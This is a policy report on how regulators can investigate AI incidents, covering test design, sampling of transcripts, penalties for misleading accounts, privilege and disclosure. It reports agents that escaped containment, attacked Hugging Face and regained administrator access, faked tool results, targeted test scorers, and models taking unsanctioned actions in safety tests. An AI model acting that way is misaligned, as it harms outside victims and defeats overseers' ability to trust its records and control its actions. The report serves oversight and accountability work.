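On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X struck a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. The driver, Walter Huang, died. In a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2018) explained that it had made Tesla a party to its investigation because Tesla built the car and could supply qualified staff to "actively assist". After becoming a party, Tesla released crash data, which the party agreement forbade. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, explained the rules to Musk by telephone on 6 April, and Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April Tesla issued another statement, which the agency considered incomplete and speculative about the cause. The next day Sumwalt told Musk that Tesla had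 lost its party status.

Tesla gave a different account. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that the company had withdrawn to pre-empt its removal, which left it free to share information with the public. The withdrawal had limited consequences for Tesla. Reuters' *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018) noted that the company might lose early access to some of the investigators' information. But it remained a party to two other investigations, and the NTSB still expected it to cooperate with data requests, according to AutoConnectedCar (2018).

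The investigators depended on Tesla to read its cars' data. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, they found no commercial tool that could read the car's records, so they relied on Tesla to convert them with its own software. Soon after the Mountain View crash, the NTSB said it needed Tesla's help to decode that car's data too. The agency evidently got the data despite the quarrel, since its preliminary report in June 2018 described the car's speed and steering in the last seconds before the impact. It's unclear, though, how much of the data Tesla had decoded before the quarrel.

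A party system would have improved the AI investigations of 2026. The NTSB decides what its investigations cover, whereas METR had to agree on seven questions with OpenAI. Those questions left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, both of which a regulator would want to know. The rule against public speculation might also have stopped Anthropic from publishing its July explanation of the break-ins, which it withdrew in September. An AI version of the rule would need exceptions for warnings to victims and legally required reports.

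However, expulsion from an investigation is a poor threat against an AI developer, because the developer would keep the model that investigators need to examine. The NTSB still had the wreck after Tesla left its investigation. Drafters should therefore separate the privileges of a party to the investigation, such as seeing the findings early, from the duty to help. A developer that broke the rules would lose those privileges but still have to help, and would be fined if it refused.

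A manufacturer's engineers also have an interest in the outcome. An air crash investigation often includes an airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union, which have reasons to contradict one another. After an AI incident, the developer may be the only obvious party. The regulator could also invite the victim and an outside research group, so that at least one engineer involved has no reason to protect the developer.

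### A request from start to finish

In the invented case of the delivery company, the developer files its final report on 19 January. The regulator then asks whether the model now on sale still has the fault. The old model attacked in 30 of 100 replays, but the developer has since retrained it.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare a fault the regulator wants to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%, in the UK institute's July tests. At that rate, 20 runs would miss the fault only about 1% of the time. But if retraining has cut the rate to 1%, 20 runs would miss it 82% of the time and 300 runs about 5% of the time, so the regulator settles on 300.

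| Item | What the request specifies |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the current model attack outsiders when its task has no permitted solution? |
| Test | 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an outsider within reach and no live internet connection |
| Main runs | Current model, cyber safeguards off, three runs of each exercise (300) |
| Product runs | Current model with its normal safeguards, one run of each exercise (100) |
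| Comparison runs | The July model, safeguards off, on 50 of the exercises |
| What counts as an attack | Any attempt to log in to, alter or send code to the outsider's system, under a rule fixed before the first run |
| Staff time | 20 person-days for officials and 10 for the developer |
| Who watches | Two officials in the developer's secure room, while a developer engineer operates the model |
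| Delivery, within three weeks | All 450 transcripts with written reasoning, including aborted runs; the exact model versions and settings; a glossary; a list of anything the engineer changed |

In the first week, the officials write the exercises and try them on an openly available model. They show the developer's engineer two samples, so the engineer can prepare the simulator, and keep the other 98 to themselves. Casper and colleagues warn that if a developer knows a test, it can adjust the model's answers to that test without fixing the underlying flaw. But their paper also quotes Anthropic as saying, of an early METR audit, that the company could have helped more if it had known the details of METR's approach. If the officials explain their method but hold back the exercises, they get most of that benefit.

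The runs take two days of the second week. If each run uses five million tokens at $5 per million, the 450 runs cost about $11,000. The model that simulates the outside world might add about the same amount. In the third week, an AI model sorts the transcripts, and the officials read every run it flags, plus 50 it doesn't flag.

A single attack in the 300 main runs would show that the fault persists. If there are none, the rate in exercises like these is probably below 1%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because three runs of the same exercise are similar and so provide less information than three separate exercises would. The comparison runs show whether the exercises can provoke the fault. If the July model attacks in 15 of its 50 runs, a clean result for the current model is evidence that it attacks less often. If the July model never attacks either, the officials need better exercises.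 They should also count how often the current model wrote that it was in a simulation.

The product runs show only whether customers' agents could carry out such an attack today. If the current model attacks only with its safeguards off, the regulator might let it stay on sale but require stricter containment whenever the developer tests it without those safeguards.

### Relying on the developer or building public expertise

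Any regulator will depend on the developer to some extent, and that dependence can affect its findings even when nobody lies. METR acknowledges that while drafting its report and negotiating redactions, it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions. A regulator with legal powers doesn't need an invitation, but it still benefits from willing engineers, because unwilling ones can answer every question truthfully without volunteering anything more.

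Anthropic has given outsiders more access than any other developer. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms Anthropic gave six METR researchers in October. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in certain categories. The company compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks.

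Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison when Anthropic's chief executive proposed the idea in September. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The revocable authority is the most serious problem, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The social ties are also a problem, but a public agency would have some of them too, because it would recruit from the same small field.

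Staffing constrains technical assessments more than one might expect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or more than half a person-year, and included some fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator with only the published version would have to take much of the reasoning on trust, so it needs some staff of its own who can see the redacted evidence.

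A public body can do a lot of testing itself. The UK institute wrote its own exercises, ran its own simulator and compared models from two developers. But it still needed the developers to provide models with their safeguards off and their full reasoning visible. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that in September Anthropic, for the first time, released a model without sending it to the institute. The institute had results for Mythos 5.1 by October, when the model was already in use. Testing by public bodies can also be dangerous, as the July incident showed.

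Public officials could sensibly write the exercises, read the transcripts and judge the results, because these skills carry over from one developer to the next. The developer can operate its own model and software, since an agency would find them very expensive to copy and would have to relearn them every few months. Even ten capable officials would make a large difference, because without them the regulator can't tell whether the help it gets is any good.

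### Who should pay

Casper and colleagues warn that companies tend to prefer auditors who reach favourable conclusions, and that auditors who depend on the fees may become lenient. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but it accepts free credits. It used $400,000 of them at OpenAI, more than $20,000 for each person-day on site, so the computing may well have cost more than the people. Few agencies could afford that much computing for every incident.

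A developer whose model is under investigation should supply computing, access and its engineers' time without charge. It can do so more cheaply than anyone else because computing credits cost it less than their list price. The public should pay the officials and outside experts, perhaps from a levy on all large developers that the government sets in advance. No investigator's income would then depend on what they found or which company they were investigating.

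Officials may ask for too much if the help is free. Each request could include a cost estimate, and a senior official could be required to sign any request above some limit, such as $100,000. The developer could take objections to an independent adjudicator, but would still have to preserve the evidence and start on the cheap parts while the adjudicator decided. A small developer's costs could be capped at a share of its revenue. The request in the delivery case would take ten days of staff time and a little over $20,000 in computing, which seems reasonable for showing that a model on sale no longer breaks into other people's servers.

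## Checking the developer's account

A regulator that has the reports, the records and an explanation still has to decide how far to believe them. A developer can give officials the wrong impression without lying, because it chooses which transcripts to hand over, how to word an answer and where to begin its account. Officials can catch much of this by comparing it with evidence that the developer didn't select.

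### How a true account can mislead

OpenAI selected the first transcripts for METR by searching for known steps of the intrusion. These transcripts were genuine but held only about 30% of the activity related to the Hugging Face attack. Such a search misses anything that nobody yet knows to look for. METR learned that some agents had faked the results of their own tools only when it had a fuller set.

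METR found the gap by sampling from a source that OpenAI hadn't filtered. It drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and searched its transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It could match only 3 of the 15. OpenAI searched more closely and matched 6, then ran a larger check that produced the 30% estimate. With the final set, METR could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent, so the missing share was probably below 5%. Officials can run the same test with a victim's logs by choosing entries at random and asking the developer for the transcript that corresponds to each one.

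A true answer to a narrow question can also hide what the official wanted to know. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" were involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Its technical report later described a separate event on 19 July, in which agents used keys left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. Those agents ran on a model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI called its next model, though the two had different later training. The July sentence was still accurate, because the agents' model was not meant for release and their target was not Hugging Face. Qualifiers like these are a warning sign, and an official can remove each one and ask whether the sentence is still true.

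A developer's account can leave out events that others report. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent using a publicly exposed access token on 13 May to look for a missing file, and others using six such tokens on 26 May, partly to set up a relay to the internet. Its account of that month doesn't mention agents probing Hugging Face for weaknesses, and OpenAI states that it has no evidence linking the 26 May events to the July attack.

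Outsiders also found other events. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) appeared a week before the Claims Journal article. The previous day, Senator Josh Hawley had written to OpenAI's chief executive to open an inquiry, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Officials should be suspicious of a timeline that begins just before the harm. They can ask for the earliest date on which any of the developer's agents used the same method or interacted with the same victim.

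Developers can also assert a cause or a fix without testing it. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning "would have caught" the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It doesn't describe any test of this claim or give a detection rate or a count of false alarms. It does describe testing a different safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky actions, on transcripts from the attack. OpenAI calls that work preliminary and doesn't say how many transcripts it used, but an official could at least ask to repeat the test.

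Some evidence supports OpenAI's explanation of the cause, since rule-breaking rose during training, which fits the idea that training rewarded it. But OpenAI reports no retraining experiment that would separate this cause from others. When a developer says what caused an incident or what would have happened under other conditions, officials should look for a comparison and the number of runs behind it.

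### What METR examined and found

METR's investigation is the most detailed outside check so far on a developer's account of an AI incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, although OpenAI had originally planned for only two. They ended up with roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning.

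OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to take that on trust, though a false statement would damage METR's reputation.

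The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and no agent tried to warn a human.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked tool results. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The known cases were small experiments, and when agents showed interest in tampering, the target was the test's automated scorer, not people. Still, these cases show that even an unredacted transcript can be wrong about what an agent did. Officials should therefore check important actions against network logs or the victim's records.

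METR says it cannot rule out subtler faking. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, so the agents could have altered it first, though METR thinks this is unlikely. The agreed scope also left out how OpenAI had handled its earlier warnings.

### Comparing METR's account with OpenAI's

OpenAI's technical report covers much more than METR's, including the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effects of training and the planned repairs. METR didn't examine most of these subjects. It didn't see OpenAI's report until both were published on 26 August, so it couldn't check the report's claims. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate "key findings", but doesn't specify which ones.

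Where the two accounts overlap, they agree on the main sequence of events but differ on several details.

| Point | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked | To find solutions to their tasks |
| Tampering with records | At least 96 transcripts contain faked tool results | No observed attempt affected the logs that its graders or monitors see |
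| Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July | Two working credentials | 14 valid credentials |
| Faulty test tasks | The test's creators estimate that 30–40% are impossible in the intended way | No model has ever solved 198 of 898 (22%) |

The disagreement about motive matters because the two motives call for different fixes. Keeping answers off the internet would help if the agents wanted answers, but if they wanted to deceive the scorer, the developer also has to address the model's willingness to fake its results. METR had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer or its code, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check the classifications closely and thinks the motives were often hard to separate, so neither account is clearly wrong.

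The statements about tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's monitors may read logs that differ from the transcripts METR received. Or OpenAI might mean that no agent altered a record after the system stored it, which would match METR's findings. An official could settle the matter by choosing ten of the 96 transcripts and asking OpenAI for what its monitor would have read.

The creators' lowest estimate is that 30 per cent of the 898 tasks, or about 269, are faulty, but only 198 remain unsolved. If that estimate is right, models have produced accepted answers to roughly 70 tasks that they couldn't have solved as intended. Neither organisation explains the discrepancy. The estimate may be too high, but METR notes that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted an answer that the agents had worked out by cheating, so an official should ask how OpenAI separates real solutions from such answers.

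### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a developer states that no agent ever considered warning a human, and officials check this by reading 100 randomly chosen transcripts. They will probably find no counterexample even if the statement is false.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website, counts three agents that considered a warning among 1,206. On those figures, a random sample of 100 would miss all three about 77% of the time. METR gives slightly different numbers: an AI search of all its roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six genuine cases. If there were three, the chance that all of them fall outside the sample is

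(1,200 / 1,300) × (1,199 / 1,299) × (1,198 / 1,298) ≈ 0.79

Each fraction is the chance that the next case falls outside the sample, given that the earlier ones did. With six cases there are six such fractions, and the chance that the sample misses every case falls to 62%.

| Transcripts read, out of 1,300 | Chance of missing all, if there are 3 | Chance of missing all, if there are 6 |
|---|---|---|
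| 100 | 79% | 62% |
| 300 | 45% | 21% |
| 650 | 12% | 2% |

Officials would have to read about 820 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three cases. Many of these transcripts are millions of tokens long, so nobody could read them properly by hand.

Random samples work much better for common behaviour. If 96 of 1,300 transcripts contain faked tool results, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them, although the reader would still have to recognise the faking. Officials should therefore use a random sample to estimate how common a behaviour is, and search every transcript to find out whether it ever happened.

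The search needs checking too. Officials can plant, say, 20 transcripts with known examples and count how many the search finds. They can also read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Even if they read 300 of those and found nothing, as many as 11 cases could plausibly remain in a set of this size. A developer that claims something "never" happened should therefore report how many transcripts it searched and how often its search finds known cases.

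### What Cruise left out

The fullest precedent for an incomplete incident account involves a driverless car. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Prosecutors said it then failed to detect her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over (Local News Matters, 2024).

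Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that the staff had planned to play the full video without explaining what it showed. Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

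An official who relied on that report would have thought that a human driver caused the accident and that the Cruise car stopped. The report left out the dragging, the part of the accident for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible. The California department learned of the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

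| Authority | Reason | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Safety, and misrepresenting safety information | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | A false record intended to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

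The NHTSA penalty came in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Two months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the criminal charge and the agreement to resolve it (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Martha Boersch, who headed the office's criminal division, said such companies must be "fully truthful" with regulators (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. Officials gave Cruise some credit for promptly investigating itself after the false report.

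The fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. Fortune (2024) describes a purge of its leadership and layoffs of about a quarter of its workforce. AI developers generally don't need a permit to test a model, so most regulators couldn't respond to a misleading report by taking one away.

### Penalties for a misleading answer

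EU law punishes incomplete answers much more readily than American law does.

| Rule | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information from a developer of a general-purpose model, given intentionally or negligently | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to national authorities about AI systems | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher (lower for small companies) |
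| California: SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements by large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal law on false statements | Knowingly and wilfully lying about or concealing an important fact | Five years in prison; $500,000 for a company |
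| US federal law on false records | Falsifying a record to obstruct an investigation | 20 years in prison; $500,000 for a company |

For a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under Article 101 is €600 million, far above any of the American fines. Unlike US federal criminal law, however, the AI Act does not allow executives to be imprisoned.

The American rules are weakest against the methods described above. A prosecutor must usually prove intent, and silence is generally a crime only if the company had a legal duty to disclose. A developer that leaves an event out of a voluntary briefing therefore takes little legal risk. Narrow answers are also fairly safe, because the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true but misleading answer under oath is not perjury, and that the questioner has to follow up. SB 53 does cover misleading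 statements, but it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The EU's fines for incomplete answers may also lead developers to answer late, or to send so many documents that the important ones are hard to find. The AI Office could reduce this risk by treating an answer as complete if the developer clearly marks any gaps and says when it expects to fill them.

### Who should investigate

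Penalties for a misleading account help only if someone discovers that it is misleading. Four kinds of investigator could discover this, and the more independent ones tend to be slower.

| Investigator | Independence | Speed | Skill and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Very low, since it is judging its own conduct | Can start at once; OpenAI published 37 days after linking its agents to the attack | Best knowledge of the system, with full access |
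| An outsider the developer chooses | Partial, since the developer can limit the scope and redact the report | METR published four weeks after agreeing terms | Often expert, but sees only what the developer allows |
| An outsider the regulator appoints | High, if the regulator sets the questions and pays | Slower to start, because of vetting and contracts | The same experts, with whatever access the law compels |
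| A public body | High, though it may face political pressure | Often slow; the US crash investigators took nearly two years over the Mountain View Tesla crash | Strong legal powers, but few specialist staff |

METR proposed independent investigations of its own in July. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered several of the factual questions on its list but neither question about causes.

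GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. It also points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require an outside investigation, even when a developer reports an incident.

The main argument against compulsion is that it could make developers less candid. OpenAI's researchers helped METR willingly, but a developer facing a compulsory inquiry might route every question through its lawyers. It might also search less thoroughly for incidents, because finding one would bring in investigators. This objection is serious, but the voluntary system has a similar flaw, since a developer with something to hide can decline to invite investigators. A compulsory system would need independent ways of detecting incidents, such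 as reports from victims and outside researchers.

A more practical objection is the shortage of investigators. If a full investigation took three people three months, ten investigations a year would require seven or eight full-time specialists. That is feasible for the EU or the US government, but probably not for each American state. Several authorities could share one factual investigation and draw their own legal conclusions from it. In the OpenAI case, the AI Office, California's attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission and a US senator were asking overlapping questions.

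Compulsory investigation seems justified when an agent has broken into an outsider's system, or when it has defeated its developer's containment in a way that could have caused serious harm. The regulator should appoint and pay the investigator, who could report the basic facts within a month and the causes within six. The developer could correct errors and ask for redactions in the public version, but the regulator would receive the full text. The EU could try this under existing law, because Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It would need new legislation to make such an investigation automatic.

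## Secrets, personal data and legal exposure

A developer can have honest reasons for withholding information from an investigation. It may want to protect trade secrets, a method that attackers could copy, people's personal data or its lawyers' advice, and it may fear that a candid report will be used in court. The law mostly lets officials see secrets and personal data but limits who else can see them. However, a developer can often refuse to hand over its lawyers' advice.

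### Trade secrets

Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. Investigators need training records to find out whether training caused an incident, so claims of commercial sensitivity will come up often.

In the EU, developers cannot refuse a binding request by claiming that the information is a trade secret. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials who obtain trade secrets, source code or other confidential business information to protect it. The officials must request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it.

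A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, which can assert confidentiality with little proof while regulators have to meet a high threshold. This is partly right, since a developer can cause delay by disputing whether a year of training records is strictly necessary. But the article does not let a developer withhold a document just by labelling it secret. The criticism applies better to publication, because officials who want to avoid a lawsuit have good reason to accept a company's confidentiality labels.

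It can also be hard to tell whether information is a trade secret or just embarrassing. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information qualifies only if it has commercial value because it is secret. A new training method would qualify, but an alert that staff wrongly dismissed probably wouldn't, since a rival couldn't profit from it. However, Article 78 also protects "confidential business information", which the Act doesn't define, and a developer could argue that this covers the alert. A regulator could require the developer to explain what a competitor would gain from each passage it marks as secret.

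The duty to delete data can also prevent officials from comparing a new escape with one from two years earlier, because their own office may have deleted the older records. At the start of an investigation, officials should write down how long they will need the evidence, including the time for checking repairs.

### Details that would help attackers

An incident report may describe an unfixed flaw or a kind of behaviour that the developer's monitors miss. Officials need these details, but publishing them could help someone repeat an attack.

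There is usually much less reason to keep a security flaw secret once someone independent has confirmed that it is fixed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its production systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Article 78 doesn't set a date for ending secrecy, but it leaves authorities free to issue warnings in the meantime.

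A regulator's files can also attract attackers, since a list of weaknesses at every large developer is more useful to them than a list from one company. To reduce this risk, officials could inspect the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and take away only notes.

### Personal data

Transcripts can contain users' conversations, employees' names and any data an agent took from outsiders. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows a company to disclose personal data when EU or national law obliges it to. A binding request therefore gives the developer a sound legal basis, provided the developer sends no more than necessary. If it hands data over voluntarily, it usually has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, so a cautious developer may prefer a formal request.

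Replacing each name with a consistent code solves much of the privacy problem. If an agent wrote to the same person four times, officials can see this without learning who the person was. But a detailed conversation can still reveal who wrote it, and officials also need real identities to check that the developer warned everyone affected.

Stolen files need more care, because a developer that copies them to a regulator spreads the victim's data further. A list of file names and the number of people affected will often be enough, and the victim can supply the rest. International requests are harder, because one authority may demand data that another forbids the developer to send. For example, an American subpoena isn't by itself a valid ground under the GDPR for sending European users' conversations to the United States.

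### Lawyers' privileged work

Companies often have lawyers direct an incident investigation, partly to keep the results confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A lawyer's memo about a dismissed alert may be privileged, but the alert itself isn't, and officials can ask the engineer who dismissed it what happened.

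Technical reports written for lawyers may or may not be privileged. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to give people suing it a security company's report, even though the bank's law firm had overseen the work. The court reasoned that the bank would have needed a very similar report anyway. A developer likewise needs to know why its agent escaped before it can repair the model, whether or not anyone sues, so it will struggle to keep its main root cause analysis privileged.

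In competition investigations, EU courts let companies withhold legal advice they received from independent lawyers, but not advice from their in-house lawyers. The courts would probably apply the same rule under the AI Act.

American law can also penalise a developer for cooperating. If a company voluntarily gives a privileged report to an agency, most federal appeals courts hold that it has given up the privilege against everyone, including people who are suing it. Congress removed this risk for banks, which can show privileged documents to their supervisors and still withhold them from others. An AI incident law could copy that rule. Without it, a developer's lawyers will sensibly advise it to withhold its privileged analysis from officials and give them only the facts.

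### Lawsuits and prosecution

A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

American companies have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, so a developer must hand over its records in response to a valid subpoena. Its employees do have this right, so an engineer who fears criminal charges can refuse to testify. That engineer may be the only person who knows why a test continued.

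EU law gives companies some protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's highest court held that the Commission could demand facts and documents but couldn't force a company to admit an infringement. It struck down questions about what the company had been trying to achieve. If the courts extend this to the AI Act, the AI Office could ask when staff saw an alert, but the developer might be able to refuse to say why they ignored it. The developer would have a weaker case for refusing to explain why the model attacked someone, because that answer needn't reveal the company's intentions.

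### What the public gets instead of the reports

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public-records law. New York's *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) does the same, and also exempts copies that the state passes to other government bodies. Both exemptions cover the whole report, even if nothing in it is sensitive, whereas under ordinary public-records law an agency can often black out the secrets and release the rest.

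Without the reports, the public can't learn from the state which company had an incident, what harm followed or whether officials responded well. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences the California reports will have, and outsiders will struggle to check.

The exemptions offer little protection to a developer that fears lawsuits. They stop a journalist from obtaining the state's copy, but a court can still order the developer to produce its own. The RAISE Act gives nobody a new right to sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), but it doesn't address suits under other laws.

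Instead of the reports, each state will produce an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated" information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The summaries go to the governor and the legislature and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's summary can also include anything else the state considers relevant to model safety. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't provide for a public summary of incidents.

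California's first summary may contain very little, because no breakout in 2026 has clearly met the legal definition. If it covers a single fatal incident, people who follow the news will probably know which company was involved. Aggregation works well with thousands of reports, but aggregating only two or three mainly removes the details that would have made them useful.

SB 53 has a better rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers can redact secrets, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The same rule would work for incident reports.

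### One report in three versions

Tiered disclosure means giving each audience the detail it needs and can keep safe. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) finds this principle in the Act's ordinary documentation rules. Under those rules, sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence, and the public gets a summary of a model's training content.

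The final report in the invented case of the delivery company could have three versions:

| Part of the report | Regulator | Other developers | Public | Reason for removing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the break-ins and their detection | Full | Full | Full | Nothing to remove |
| Victims | Three named companies | Number and industry | Number, and names if they agree | Victims' security and reputation |
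| How the agent got out | Every step, with gateway settings | Type of gap and how to test for it | "A gap in our network controls, now closed" | Attackers could reuse the steps |
| Files copied | Full list | Types of file | Types of file, and whether they held personal data | Personal data and victims' secrets |
| The test | Code, tasks and scoring | How it rewarded copied answers | That it rewarded copied answers | Trade secrets; a published test is also easier to cheat on |
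| Replays | All transcripts | Method, results and number of runs | Results and number of runs | Transcripts contain attack methods |
| Staff decisions | Messages and names | Sequence of decisions, by job title | Main decisions and their dates | Employees' privacy |
| Lawyers' advice | Omitted, but the facts appear elsewhere | Omitted | Omitted | Privilege |

The public version could fit on a page, and readers would still learn the embarrassing but not secret fact that the developer took 86 days to notice the break-ins.

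Other developers need more technical detail than the public, because an engineer can't work out what to check from "a gap in our network controls". But they shouldn't receive the test's code, or they could use the report to copy a rival's work. The regulator should see all three versions before the developer releases them, and reject any version whose missing details would change a reader's conclusion.

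### What redaction did to METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good example of what happens when outsiders get an expert's conclusion without most of the evidence for it, although the assessment didn't concern an incident.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The published benchmark analysis gives a main estimate of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method give results from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. Readers can check this analysis, but not how far the unpublished evidence supports a figure near two.

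Anthropic redacted intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as a central conclusion that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers have to take this largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report.

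The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. Readers therefore know which conclusions they can't check. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR, so she is partly arguing against taking her own organisation's word.

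A shortened public version can mislead even when it is accurate. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the company's overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The private version also described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but "about two" would have been more informative.

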